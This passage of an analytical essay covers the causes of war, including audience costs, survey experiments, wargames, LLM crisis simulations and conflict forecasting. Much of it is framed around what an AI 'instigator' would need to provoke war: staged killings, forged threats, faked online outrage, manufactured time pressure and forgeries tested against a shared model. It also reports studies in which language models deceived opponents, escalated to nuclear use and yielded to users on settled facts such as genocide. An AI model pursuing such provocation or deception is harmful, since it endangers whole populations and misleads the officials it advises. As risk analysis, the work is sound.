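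A column in The Japan Times treats the study as evidence that today's powers could stumble into war through mutual optimism, in which both sides expect to do well. Friedman more cautiously suggests that the bias towards believing a statement may contribute to mutual optimism, but he did not ask officials whether their own country would win a war. An official who is far too sure his country would lose is also overconfident, and his mistake makes war less likely. The surveys also did not include officials from China or other likely opponents of NATO.

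The bargaining model gives some idea of how much a bias of this size would matter. Suppose two rivals' estimates of their own chances of winning also add up to 110 per cent, with A's at 65 and B's at 45. This disagreement of 0.1 rules out a deal only if the total costs of war are below a tenth of the value of the prize. If each side's costs are 0.1, they can still settle, but an instigator would have to add only another 0.1 to the disagreement to prevent a deal, rather than the 0.2 needed without the bias.

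Friedman measured quick intuitions, which formal analysis may correct. He cites David Mandel and Alan Barnes's study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which were underconfident. But leaders do not always wait for such analysis. Friedman notes that senior members of the George W. Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq.

A little training also helps. Some officials spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups before they began. Their average squared error fell from 0.291 to 0.274, although answering "50 per cent" every time would have given 0.25.

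### Why backing down can be expensive

A leader who judges the odds of war correctly may still fight if retreat would ruin him at home. Audience costs are the domestic political damage a leader suffers for making a threat and then backing down. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis in which each government can attack, back down or keep escalating, and audience costs rise as the crisis continues. A government that keeps escalating despite these costs shows its resolve. Fearon expected democracies to send clearer signals because voters can remove a leader who retreats. But if both governments escalate for long enough, backing down becomes worse for each of them than fighting.

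The earlier bargaining example shows both effects. A would rather fight than accept less than 0.5 of a territory, and B would rather fight than let A have more than 0.7. Suppose A's leader publicly promises to get at least 0.7, and breaking the promise would hurt him as much as losing 0.12 of the territory. He would now rather fight than accept less than 0.62. If B understands this, A gets a better deal and there is no war.

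Suppose B's leader has also promised to concede no more than 0.5, with the same penalty for breaking his promise. He will then concede at most 0.58, so no deal is possible. If the penalty for each broken promise were only 0.08, A would need 0.58 and B would concede up to 0.62, so they could still settle. With promises like these, war follows when the two leaders' audience costs add up to more than the total costs of war.

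An instigator could not create this trap just by forging a threat in A's name, because A's leader could disown it. The instigator would have to goad the leader into making a real threat.

### Experiments on empty threats

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, gave the first direct evidence that voters punish empty threats. More than a thousand American adults read about a country that invades its neighbour. In one version, the president says the United States will stay out, and it does. In another, he threatens to drive the invaders back and then does nothing. The invasion succeeds in both versions, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. Disapproval rose further if he had also moved or used troops before backing down.

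Robert Trager and Lynn Vavreck point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare the public support a president loses by backing down with the support lost by going to war. A president who would lose 16 points by backing down might lose more in a long war.

Some of the disapproval may also be a reaction to the threat itself. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger (2016) added a version in which the president carries out his threat, which let them separate anger at his inconsistency from anger at his belligerence in making the threat. They found both, and concluded that experiments like Tomz's may overstate how much people care about consistency. Only the anger at inconsistency pushes a leader towards war. If 6 of Tomz's 16 points were anger at the threat itself, the president would lose those 6 whatever he did next, and could save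 only 10 by fighting. Kertzer and Brutger also found that the balance depends on the leader's supporters, because doves object more to threats and hawks more to retreats.

A public that values consistency can also help keep the peace. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) argue in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* that such a public should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it.

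Michael Levendusky and Michael Horowitz's experiment in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012) is probably the most troublesome for an instigator. They found that the public punishes a president much less for backing down if he explains that new information changed his mind. Proof that a third party staged the incident would give him an ideal explanation. It would help less if publishing it would expose the government's sources, or if the public no longer believed the government.

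### The historians' objections

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubt that audience costs matter much outside surveys. They argue that leaders usually keep their threats vague so they can back down, and that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier speech. Voters may also demand action to defend national honour even when the leader has made no threat. Foreign dictators often do not understand the domestic pressures on a democratic leader, so they miss the signal.

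Trachtenberg (2012), in *Audience Costs*, examined about a dozen crises between great powers. He looked for cases in which one side gave way because it saw that the other's public commitments had made retreat too damaging, and found little evidence that this decided any of the crises.

Supporters of the theory reply that the largest audience costs are the hardest to observe, a point Kenneth Schultz had made in 2001. Leaders who would lose office by backing down will carry out their threats or avoid making any, so a historian who studies retreats will find only leaders who had almost nothing to lose. *Higher Costs, More Wars*, a summary of a statistical study, describes an attempt to avoid this problem by estimating each country's audience costs from its behaviour in disputes. The study found that higher audience costs lead countries to start more conflicts, though such estimates depend on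 the model of crises used to produce them.

Schultz's reply explains why historians seldom see leaders punished, but it answers Trachtenberg less well, because a rival that gave way in response to a commitment should sometimes have said so in its private papers. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, point out a similar gap in the experiments, many of which survey the threatening state's citizens rather than the people the threat is meant to impress.

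The historical criticism seems to me more convincing about how crises end than about what leaders fear. Kennedy's secret promise over the missiles in Turkey suggests that he expected a public trade to hurt him politically, but also that he could avoid that harm. An instigator would therefore need the leader to have made public, specific commitments and to have no private way out.

### Do incidents make people want to fight?

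A leader may face pressure to act even if he has threatened nobody. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, tested whether an incident increases the public's resolve or, by showing how dangerous a dispute is, reduces it. In February 2016 they recruited 1,761 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All of them read about a tense dispute with China over American military operations in the East China Sea, and then one of five versions of recent events:

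- no incident
- China deliberately shoots down an American plane and kills the pilot
- a Chinese plane makes dangerous passes and nearly hits an American one
- a Chinese plane makes the same passes, but hits the American plane and kills the pilot
- an American pilot dies when his plane crashes in a storm

The table shows how many respondents would use force or accept economic losses to uphold the American claim.

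| Incident | Would use military force | Would accept some economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 57% |
| Deliberate attack | 64% | 66% |
| Near miss | 46% | 58% |
| Fatal collision | 58% | 66% |

The crash in the storm had no detectable effect, so a pilot's death on duty was not enough to make people more willing to fight. They reacted when another state had caused the death. The comparison between the near miss and the collision is especially useful because the Chinese pilot behaves the same way in both. Respondents did not think China more aggressive or powerful after the collision than after the near miss, but support for using force was still 12 points higher. Dafoe and colleagues attribute this to concern for reputation and honour. After an attack or collision, respondents gave more weight to punishing China and honouring the dead pilot.

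The experiment also varied whether experts were said to consider the United States or China militarily stronger in the area. The attack affected resolve six to ten times as much as this information. If ministers think like these respondents, a staged killing would influence them more than a forged report about the balance of power.

Dafoe and colleagues write that their results support the fear that a collision or similar incident could provoke a war. That claim is stronger than the survey answers support. After the attack, 58 per cent of respondents would accept at least a low risk of war, up from 42 per cent. But only 6 per cent would uphold the American claim however great the risk of war, up from 3 per cent, and only 7 per cent would accept more than 3,000 American military deaths, up from 5 per cent. In every version, respondents' main concern was avoiding a conflict that could kill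 people. A real collision in 2001 killed a Chinese pilot and did not lead to war.

Respondents also knew who was responsible, so the experiment suggests how the public might react if an instigator had already framed China successfully, but not how it would react while the government was still investigating.

*Provocation, Bargaining, and War* (Cho, Haynes and Yoder, 2024) models threats that make the target angrier and so more resolved. Because such threats are riskier to make, they can be more credible. A forged threat might gain credibility in the same way if it were insulting enough, provided the target believed it came from the supposed sender.

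### From a respondent's answer to a cabinet's decision

Survey respondents have a few minutes, a short description of the facts and nothing at stake, while a cabinet can ask for more evidence, talk to the rival, choose a smaller response or wait. Respondents also give their first reaction, which may fade. India took 11 to 15 days to strike after each of the three militant attacks that it answered with force, so opinion on the day of an attack may matter less than opinion two weeks later.

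However, public opinion seems to affect politicians. In *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2020) described a hypothetical crisis to members of Israel's parliament and varied the reported level of public support for using force. The politicians were more willing to use force if they read that most of the public supported it. This is better evidence about governments than a survey of ordinary citizens, but it still comes from a questionnaire rather than from decisions in a real crisis.

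A rise in support for force from 40 to 64 per cent would matter most to a leader who was undecided and thought that voters would remember the incident. It would probably matter much less to one convinced that the war would be a disaster. Baliga and Sjöström's domestic reward for reacting likewise changes the decisions only of leaders who are close to indifferent.

### Outrage when leaders control the news

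Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that audience costs depend on a free press, because without one the public cannot reliably learn whether a leader's foreign policy has failed. If leaders cannot control the news, outrage can build before they decide what to do. An instigator could then reach the public directly, but journalists could also expose the deception.

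If leaders do control the news, public outrage more often results from their decision to fight than causes it. Dafoe and colleagues list several attacks that governments or their own forces staged to justify a war, including one on a Swedish town in 1788 that the king of Sweden arranged and blamed on Russia. As in Kahn's "arranged accidents", the people who staged these attacks already wanted to fight. An outsider trying to provoke such a government into war would first have to persuade its leaders, who could otherwise keep the incident out of the papers.

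China is between these extremes, because its government censors the news but still worries about public anger. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe 2019) reports two survey experiments there on territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened to use force, so Chinese leaders can face something like audience costs. But respondents approved of vague threats that the government didn't carry out. Approval also rose when the government justified restraint by promising success later. Chinese leaders can therefore satisfy some of the demand for toughness with words alone.

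Other work suggests that words are not always enough. Weiss (2016), in *Here’s what China’s people really think about the South China Sea*, reports that public approval of the Chinese government dipped after American naval patrols in October 2015 and January 2016. Chinese state media had denounced the patrols as provocative, so the government had helped create the pressure it faced. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, find that leaders who invoke a foreign provocation face more disapproval if they then fail to act, even when the provocation is exaggerated or hypothetical. If state media had repeated a false report, the government might find it hard to drop quietly.

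The Chinese government also has ways to calm the public. In 2014, after rioters in Vietnam killed several Chinese workers, it suppressed anti-Vietnamese demonstrations. In *Can China Back Down?*, Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston surveyed Chinese citizens about an imaginary conflict with Japan. Their results suggest that leaders could reduce public demand for force by threatening economic sanctions, appealing to China's peaceful identity or accepting mediation by the United Nations.

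These methods may work less well once an incident is widely known. *How Crisis Visibility Conditions Public Opinion Influence on Foreign Policy* compares several crises and finds that China escalated in the most visible ones but held back in the one that drew little attention. Anger on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, grew more under posts by nationalist bloggers than under those by state media. The comparison includes only one little-noticed crisis, but it suggests that an instigator would want an incident with witnesses and video.

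Foreign governments also watch this anger for signs of resolve. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that allowing street protests is a credible signal because they could turn against the regime. Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, argues that online anger can also work as a signal, and that a wave of it in 2012 helped China deter the Philippines from resisting its seizure of Scarborough Shoal, a disputed reef.

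An instigator could try to fake such a wave with thousands of false accounts. If the rival took it as proof of resolve, it might give way, as Chubb believes the Philippines did. The instigator would then have made war less likely. But Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, find that foreigners who already dislike China are more likely to see it as resolute, and suggest that this may harden their opposition to compromise. Fake anger could therefore make some governments less able to concede.

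## Laboratory games, wargames and simulations with language models

Games come closer to a real crisis than surveys do, because players face the consequences of their choices. But the researcher still writes the briefing and decides which moves are possible and what they achieve. A game can show how people or machines choose under those rules, but not how often wars begin, because nobody knows how often governments face a situation like the one in the game.

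### Playing the commitment problem for money

Fearon's two explanations of war, private information and commitment problems, are hard to separate in historical cases because a government that fears its rival's growing power is usually also unsure of its rival's strength. Kai Quek separated them in the laboratory in *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015). Participants played bargaining games with payoffs taken from the formal models, and a player whose rival went back on a deal lost money. Conflict was much more common when the game included a commitment problem. When power was shifting, adding private information made no significant difference to the rate of conflict.

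This supports Powell's view that commitment problems can cause war even without uncertainty. The comparison covered only games in which power was shifting and players already had a strong reason to fight, so it does not show that private information is harmless. The shift in power was also part of the rules, whereas an instigator would have to convince a government that power was shifting.

Other experiments suggest that players can often escape the problem. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that high fighting costs almost eliminated such wars if the rising power began with a large enough offer. Roman Sheremeta and his co-authors found that, even without a binding agreement, people often avoided conflict by accepting the outcome of a procedure for settling disputes. When joining the procedure was costly, there was more conflict overall but much less among the groups that chose to join.

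### Wargames on the loss of drones and crewed aircraft

Laboratory volunteers seldom know much about military operations, but for *Wargame of Drones* (2022) Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and assigned them at random to seven teams. Each team acted as a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a crisis between two fictional states. One state had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the other, which was an American ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a drone, and the other three read that it had a crew of four, all of whom died.

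All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes, two of them despite worrying about unwanted escalation. None of the four drone teams recommended strikes. They preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. If the crew had made no difference, there would have been a one-in-35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were exactly the three that had lost a crew.

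Two real incidents fit this result. Russia publicly ignored Turkey's downing of a Russian drone in October 2015, but after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian Su-24 a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg argues more generally that drones make military operations more frequent but less likely to grow into larger conflicts.

An instigator who wanted a reprisal would therefore probably have to get someone killed. Even then, real governments have sometimes been more cautious than these teams, and the United States did not retaliate militarily when it lost the EC-121 in 1969. The teams were drafting advice for a commander, who would have had to persuade a president, and they faced no opponent who could hit back.

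Most wargames give every player the same information, so they cannot isolate the effect of one fact. Lin-Greenberg names the wargames run by Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021) as a notable exception. Jacquelyn Schneider has also used reports of past wargames as historical evidence and co-wrote two of the first studies of how language models behave in a crisis.

### The first language models in simulated crises

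A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of human writing to generate text. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) put several models in charge of simulated states and found that they tended to escalate. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had models play a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China that national security experts had also played. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarizes the results: the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to the scenario's wording, and could not meaningfully represent differences between opponents. Both 2024 studies used models now several generations old.

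### Payne's nuclear tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, set three newer models against each other: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models acted as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

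On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, declared an intention and chose an action from a list of 30, which ran from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. The action did not have to match the declared intention. If a model chose an action at the nuclear end of the list, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. When this happened, the simulation told only that model that the change was an accident.

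| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of threats against cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% (both accidents) |
| Action matched declared intention | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

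In 95 per cent of the games, at least one model reached the level of tactical nuclear use, which begins with a nuclear strike on a military target. No model chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when it was losing. The closest move to a concession was returning forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of moves.

Payne's count of tactical nuclear use includes every action above that level, two of which are threats rather than attacks, so the share of games with an actual nuclear strike may be lower. The university's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), says only that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios. War on the Rocks considers the paper more carefully qualified than most of the headlines about it, which included Live Science's *AI war games almost always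 escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

The design also encouraged escalation. *AI goes nuclear war game study raises hard questions about machine judgment* (2026) reports that a senior RAND researcher raised this possibility, and the scoring rules support it. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a side that gained enough won. Threats against cities had little effect on territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave the models a reason to use one. The briefings also warned of disaster if a leader hesitated or backed down. But the models were not forced to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

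Another critic, writing on the online forum LessWrong in *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the models' totals include 46 accidents. This matters most for all-out nuclear war, which the models reached three times. Gemini chose it once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice after choosing lesser actions that the simulation made more extreme. Payne explains this in the text, but readers who look only at the totals could easily think that GPT-5.2 was the most willing to destroy cities.

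### Deception, threats and false warnings

Payne concludes that the models deliberately deceived each other. His best evidence is that Claude did what it had declared 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but went further than it had declared in 60 to 70 per cent of its moves at higher levels.

Payne's most dramatic example is less convincing. In one game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign, which he describes as exploiting its reputation. But GPT-5.2 declared exactly that action on the same turn, and an accident then turned it into an all-out attack. According to Payne's most detailed account of the rules, Gemini would not have seen the declaration until the following turn. Declarations could therefore build or damage a reputation but not mislead an opponent about the current move.

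Threats seldom made an opponent retreat. The models issued 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of them. Payne gives the de-escalation rate after nuclear use as 18 per cent in the main text and 14 per cent in an appendix. These rates would be easier to interpret alongside the de-escalation rate after moves that contained no threat.

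If real governments reacted this way, a forged nuclear threat would be more likely to provoke than to deter them. But restraint did not calm opponents either. In King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, Payne writes that opponents learned to rely on GPT-5.2's passivity in games without a deadline and safely escalated past it. This pattern resembles chicken more than the stag hunt.

In one scenario, which resembles what an instigator might try, the leader received a warning that the opponent was about to launch a massive nuclear strike and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, chose an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn. Claude, playing against Gemini, first sent its forces back to their starting positions, because the intelligence had "significant gaps" and acting on it could cause the war Claude was trying to prevent. It later escalated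 and won. Each result comes from a single game, and Gemini was following its instructions fairly literally, since according to the briefing, failing to strike first meant certain destruction. The games still suggest that the choice of model could determine whether a false warning succeeds.

Deadlines seem to have mattered too. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne says he cannot fully separate the effect of time from the rest of the scenario, since the games with deadlines also tended to have higher stakes. The result is consistent with Schelling's view that mischief is most dangerous when leaders feel they have to act quickly. An instigator might therefore fabricate time pressure as well as a reason to fight.

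A model that had an accident could have explained it in a public statement, much as Israel quickly admitted attacking the USS Liberty. In several passages that Payne quotes, the model instead planned to exploit the opponent's mistake. Gemini wrote that it would use its new reputation as a "madman" to secure its gains. A few quotations from about 780,000 words of reasoning cannot show how common this was.

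Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all of his findings. He also expected newer versions, which might behave differently, to replace these models soon, and they have.

### When users press a model for balance

A model can make a conflict worse without choosing any military action, for example by helping an official write a misleading report. In *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?*, Kryshtal (2026) tested nine configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Each had 90 short conversations about conflicts such as those in Ukraine, Myanmar and the Balkans. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 10, and Kryshtal counted 7 or more as a failure. A failing answer might treat genocide denial as a reasonable opinion or overlook an ethnic slur.

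Failure rates ranged from 6 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini to 47 per cent for Grok 4. The models failed much more often when the user pressed for "balance" on a matter that courts or strong evidence had settled. Under this pressure, five of the nine configurations failed at least 80 per cent of the time, and Grok 4's rate rose from 20 to 87 per cent. In one conversation, Grok 4 agreed to remove the word "genocide" from the title of a summary about Srebrenica and to present the legal finding as one view among several. Claude Sonnet 4, when allowed to reason at length before answering, failed 7 per cent of the time with or without the pressure.

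The test has several weaknesses. The conversations were artificial and all in English. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was also one of the models under test, though two peacebuilding practitioners independently scored a sample of conversations to help calibrate the scale. A failure means only that an answer could mislead someone or deepen a division, not that it would lead to fighting.

Kryshtal's results matter for instigation because they show how easily a user can talk some models out of an established fact. The users in the test asked for more doubt than the evidence justified, but a minister who wanted to retaliate might ask for less doubt, and a compliant model might then play down evidence that the accused state was innocent. Kryshtal did not test this, and considers a general tendency to please the user to be only one of several possible explanations for the models' failures.

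### What a machine adviser might do to delay and doubt

Payne told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that models already advise human strategists (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). The American military used Claude during its January 2026 raid on Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise argues that AI will matter mainly by affecting how people think about escalation.

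Governments have often avoided escalating an incident because somebody waited, as Kennedy did, or doubted the first report, as Petrov did. A machine adviser that only summarized evidence and drafted options might leave these habits unchanged. It could strengthen them by listing other explanations for every attack, as Friedman recommends, or by pointing out gaps in the intelligence, as Claude did. But if it produced a complete plan for retaliation within minutes, officials would lose a practical reason to wait. An adviser that never suggested a concession, like the models in Payne's games, might lead them to overlook one.

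Whether faster analysis helps depends on how much it shortens the wait before a strike. To use invented numbers, suppose a government has a 20 per cent chance each day of discovering that a third party staged an attack. If it waits 12 days before striking, roughly as India has done, it has a 93 per cent chance of finding out first. If an adviser doubles the daily chance to 40 per cent but leads the government to strike after two days, the chance falls to 64 per cent. To make up for the lost time, the adviser would have to raise the daily chance to about 74 per cent.

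Kryshtal also warns that many organizations relying on the same models will share the same distortions. If two intelligence agencies consulted one model about a forged document, a minister might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. An instigator with access to that model could also test forgeries on it until one succeeded, which it could not do with the minister.

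## Forecasting evidence and what an AI instigator would need to predict

An instigator that cannot test a deception on a minister beforehand has to predict how he will react, and then how the rival government will respond. Political scientists have tried for decades to predict wars that nobody had secretly engineered. One of them has argued that the bargaining model implies a limit on how well anyone can predict war.

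### Why the start of a war may be unpredictable

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, begins with wars that come from private information. Suppose state A learns that B's army is better than it thought. A will demand less, so the quality of B's army is no longer a reason for them to fight. Whatever A has not learned cannot influence its demand. War therefore comes from the errors that remain after A has allowed for everything it knows, and neither A nor an outsider with the same information can predict them. (Statisticians call the unexplained part of an outcome the error term.)

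Gartzke compares a government to an archer who adjusts for everything she knows about her bow and the conditions but still cannot land every arrow in the same spot. He expects researchers to become good at predicting which states will have crises, but to do little better than chance at predicting which of those crises become wars.

Gartzke's original proof seemed to show that crises of this kind become wars half the time. Coletta and Gartzke (2003) correct it in *Testing War in the Error Term*. In their example, two states dispute $100, each has an even chance of winning, and war costs A $20, so A expects $30 from fighting. B's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to $50, and only B knows it. If A demands $75, which an average B would just accept, B fights half the time and A gets $52.50 on average. If A demands $65, B fights only 30 per cent of the time and A averages $54.50,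 the most it can get. If war cost A $50, it would demand only $50 and there would be no war.

A forecaster who knew A's cost and the range of B's possible costs could therefore put the risk at 30 per cent, but could not say which crises would end in war. Coletta and Gartzke add that researchers can seldom measure these costs, so researchers usually cannot estimate the risk either.

The argument applies only to people who know no more than the governments do. Gartzke accepts that someone with access to both sides' private information might be able to predict war. In the example, an outsider who had read B's secret papers would know that its cost was $10 and that it would refuse a demand for $65. An AI system that had broken into both governments' files could be in this position.

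Gartzke also thinks that commitment problems seldom cause war, because governments would foresee that such wars would be long and ruinous. Powell thinks commitment problems do explain some major wars. If he is right, these wars should be easier to predict, since the shifts in power behind them often appear in public data years in advance.

Investors had a strong reason to foresee wars because wars affect the value of government debt. Using bond yields from 1816 to 2007, *Market anticipations of conflict onsets* (Chadefaux, 2017) finds that investors tended to underestimate the risk of war. Their surprise supports Gartzke's claim that wars are hard to foresee. But Gartzke also assumes that governments' beliefs are right on average. If governments shared the investors' bias, a forecaster who knew about it could predict wars better than the governments did.

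### Forecasts of wars and their false alarms

Newspapers give some warning of war. Chadefaux (2014), in *Early warning signals for war in the news*, built a weekly index of risk from a century of articles and compared it with every war since 1900, within and between countries. He could predict the start of a war within the next few months with up to 85 per cent confidence, using only information available at the time. For wars between states, the signals appeared more than a year in advance.

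These results are compatible with Gartzke's argument, because the index could be detecting the crises, which he expected to be predictable, without showing which of them will end in war.

Because wars are rare, even a good index raises far more false alarms than correct warnings. In a conference abstract about the same work, Chadefaux reports forecasting over 70 per cent of large wars, with false alarms in 16 per cent of observations. If 50 out of 10,000 observations came shortly before a large war, the index would give about 35 correct warnings and 1,600 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 47 would be right. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.35 per cent. As VoxEU's *Why we fail to prevent civil wars* explains, a forecaster who warns only at high levels of risk raises fewer false alarms but misses more conflicts.

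An alarm could still help an instigator compare disputes. In this example, the estimated chance of a large war rises from 0.5 per cent to about 2 per cent after an alarm. But an instigator that took every alarm to mean that one more push would start a war would nearly always be wrong.

Much of the recent forecasting work is about conflict within countries, where violence recurs often enough to train models on. ViEWS, an early-warning system for political violence, held a competition to forecast changes in the number of deaths. *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), reports that models could beat a simple baseline some months ahead. Even simple models did well if they used data on where and when people had recently been fighting. Such data is least helpful for predicting a war between two states that are at peace.

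PRIO's *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* compares forecasts made in 2011 with the conflicts of 2010 to 2018 and also finds them reasonably accurate, especially for major conflicts, though they missed some important regional shifts. News reports improve the forecasts of newer models. In *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025), two models trained on news reports forecast whether violence between pairs of opponents would rise, fall, continue or be absent in the following month. They scored almost twice as high as a baseline that most entrants in forecasting competitions cannot beat, while a larger and more complex model scored below that baseline.

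Forecasting disputes between states is harder because they are so rare. *Catching the trigger including automated event data in interstate conflict prediction*, from the Dutch research centre HCSS, presents a model that uses 11 structural features and monthly counts of 268 kinds of news event to predict militarized disputes, most of which never become wars. Peaceful months were so common that the researchers left many of them out of the data. This can help a model learn, but a score on such a sample would be misleading. Suppose a model detects 80 per cent of disputes and raises false alarms in 10 per cent of peaceful months. If half of the months contain a dispute, 89 per cent of its alarms are right, but if only one month in 1,000 does, fewer than 1 per cent are.

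Lars-Erik Cederman and Nils Weidmann made a more general criticism in *Science* in 2017. They argued that prediction is possible only within a very limited scope because history is complex and the data are poor, according to the University of Konstanz's *Essay in Science on conflict prediction*. Better data might remove the second obstacle, but history would still be complex.

### AI forecasters in 2026

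AI systems became much better at general forecasting during 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported that professional human forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between the best AI systems and skilled human forecasters on its own test.

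On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winning AI's developer spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. Entrants forecast the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, among other things.

The result is limited evidence, because the questions covered only about four months and the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. It attributes the systems' success mainly to speed, because they can do a week of human research in half an hour. One system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia. This is a great advantage when the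 answer depends on scattered public documents, but less of one when the answer depends on what a president's advisers are telling him in private.

Older models were poor at forecasting conflict. In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025), GPT-4 predicted whether conflict in a country would escalate, de-escalate, remain stable or be absent over a month. It was right 17 per cent of the time for Somalia and 75 per cent for Sudan. The Sudan result is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because the detailed scores are exactly what a model would get by giving the same answer every month. Giving GPT-4 additional documents did not improve its accuracy in any of the five countries. Current systems are much better forecasters, but their tournament results do not show how much better they are at this task.

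Governments can buy these forecasts too. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that one company, Mantic, has worked for the British government, and mentions questions about the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz. By Gartzke's reasoning, two governments with the same good forecast would allow for it in their bargaining. An instigator would therefore gain most from forecasts better than theirs, or from information they did not share.

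### From predicting events to predicting reactions

Forecasters in a tournament might predict whether A will mobilize its army by December. An instigator would need to know whether A will mobilize if it sees a particular forgery, and whether it would have done so anyway.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* defines a conditional forecast as a forecast of what will happen if some condition holds. About a year before the essay appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still worse at conditional forecasting than the best human forecasters.

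Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what causes what. Suppose mobilization usually follows reports of secret arming. Both may happen because the rival really is hostile, in which case a false report about a peaceful rival might have much less effect. A forecaster could try to separate these causes by comparing many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to compare but not for a machine. The essay mentions at least one company that tries something similar, but cites no study of how well it works.

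Researchers at the institute plan to test such causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one thing, and watch what happens, which nobody can do with a real crisis. An instigator could practise in simulations, but it would learn how simulated leaders react rather than real ones. The wargames with language models also showed that different models can react very differently to the same warning.

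Forecasters also do badly when the past is a poor guide. They usually start with how often similar events have happened, then adjust for what is unusual about the present case. This method has repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year, one of a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. A war instigated by an AI would also have no close precedent. The instigator would have some idea how often ordinary incidents lead to war, but not how often they do so when governments know that an AI may have staged them.

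### Arguments that AI could cause a war

Much of the writing on AI and war is about how states would react to AI, rather than about an AI that sets out to start a war. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* considers a period in which AI automates research and military technology changes much faster than today. One state might get so far ahead that its rivals could no longer retaliate, so a rival might attack before this happened. Each state would also have more secrets about its weapons. Leaders might not understand what was happening, and national pride might make them reluctant to give up sovereignty for peace. The essay excludes wars that misaligned AI systems start on purpose, because they would come about differently.

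If this account is right, more disputes would be close to the threshold for war in such a period, so an instigator might be able to start one with smaller lies. But if rapid change confused leaders, their reactions would also be harder to predict from their past behaviour.

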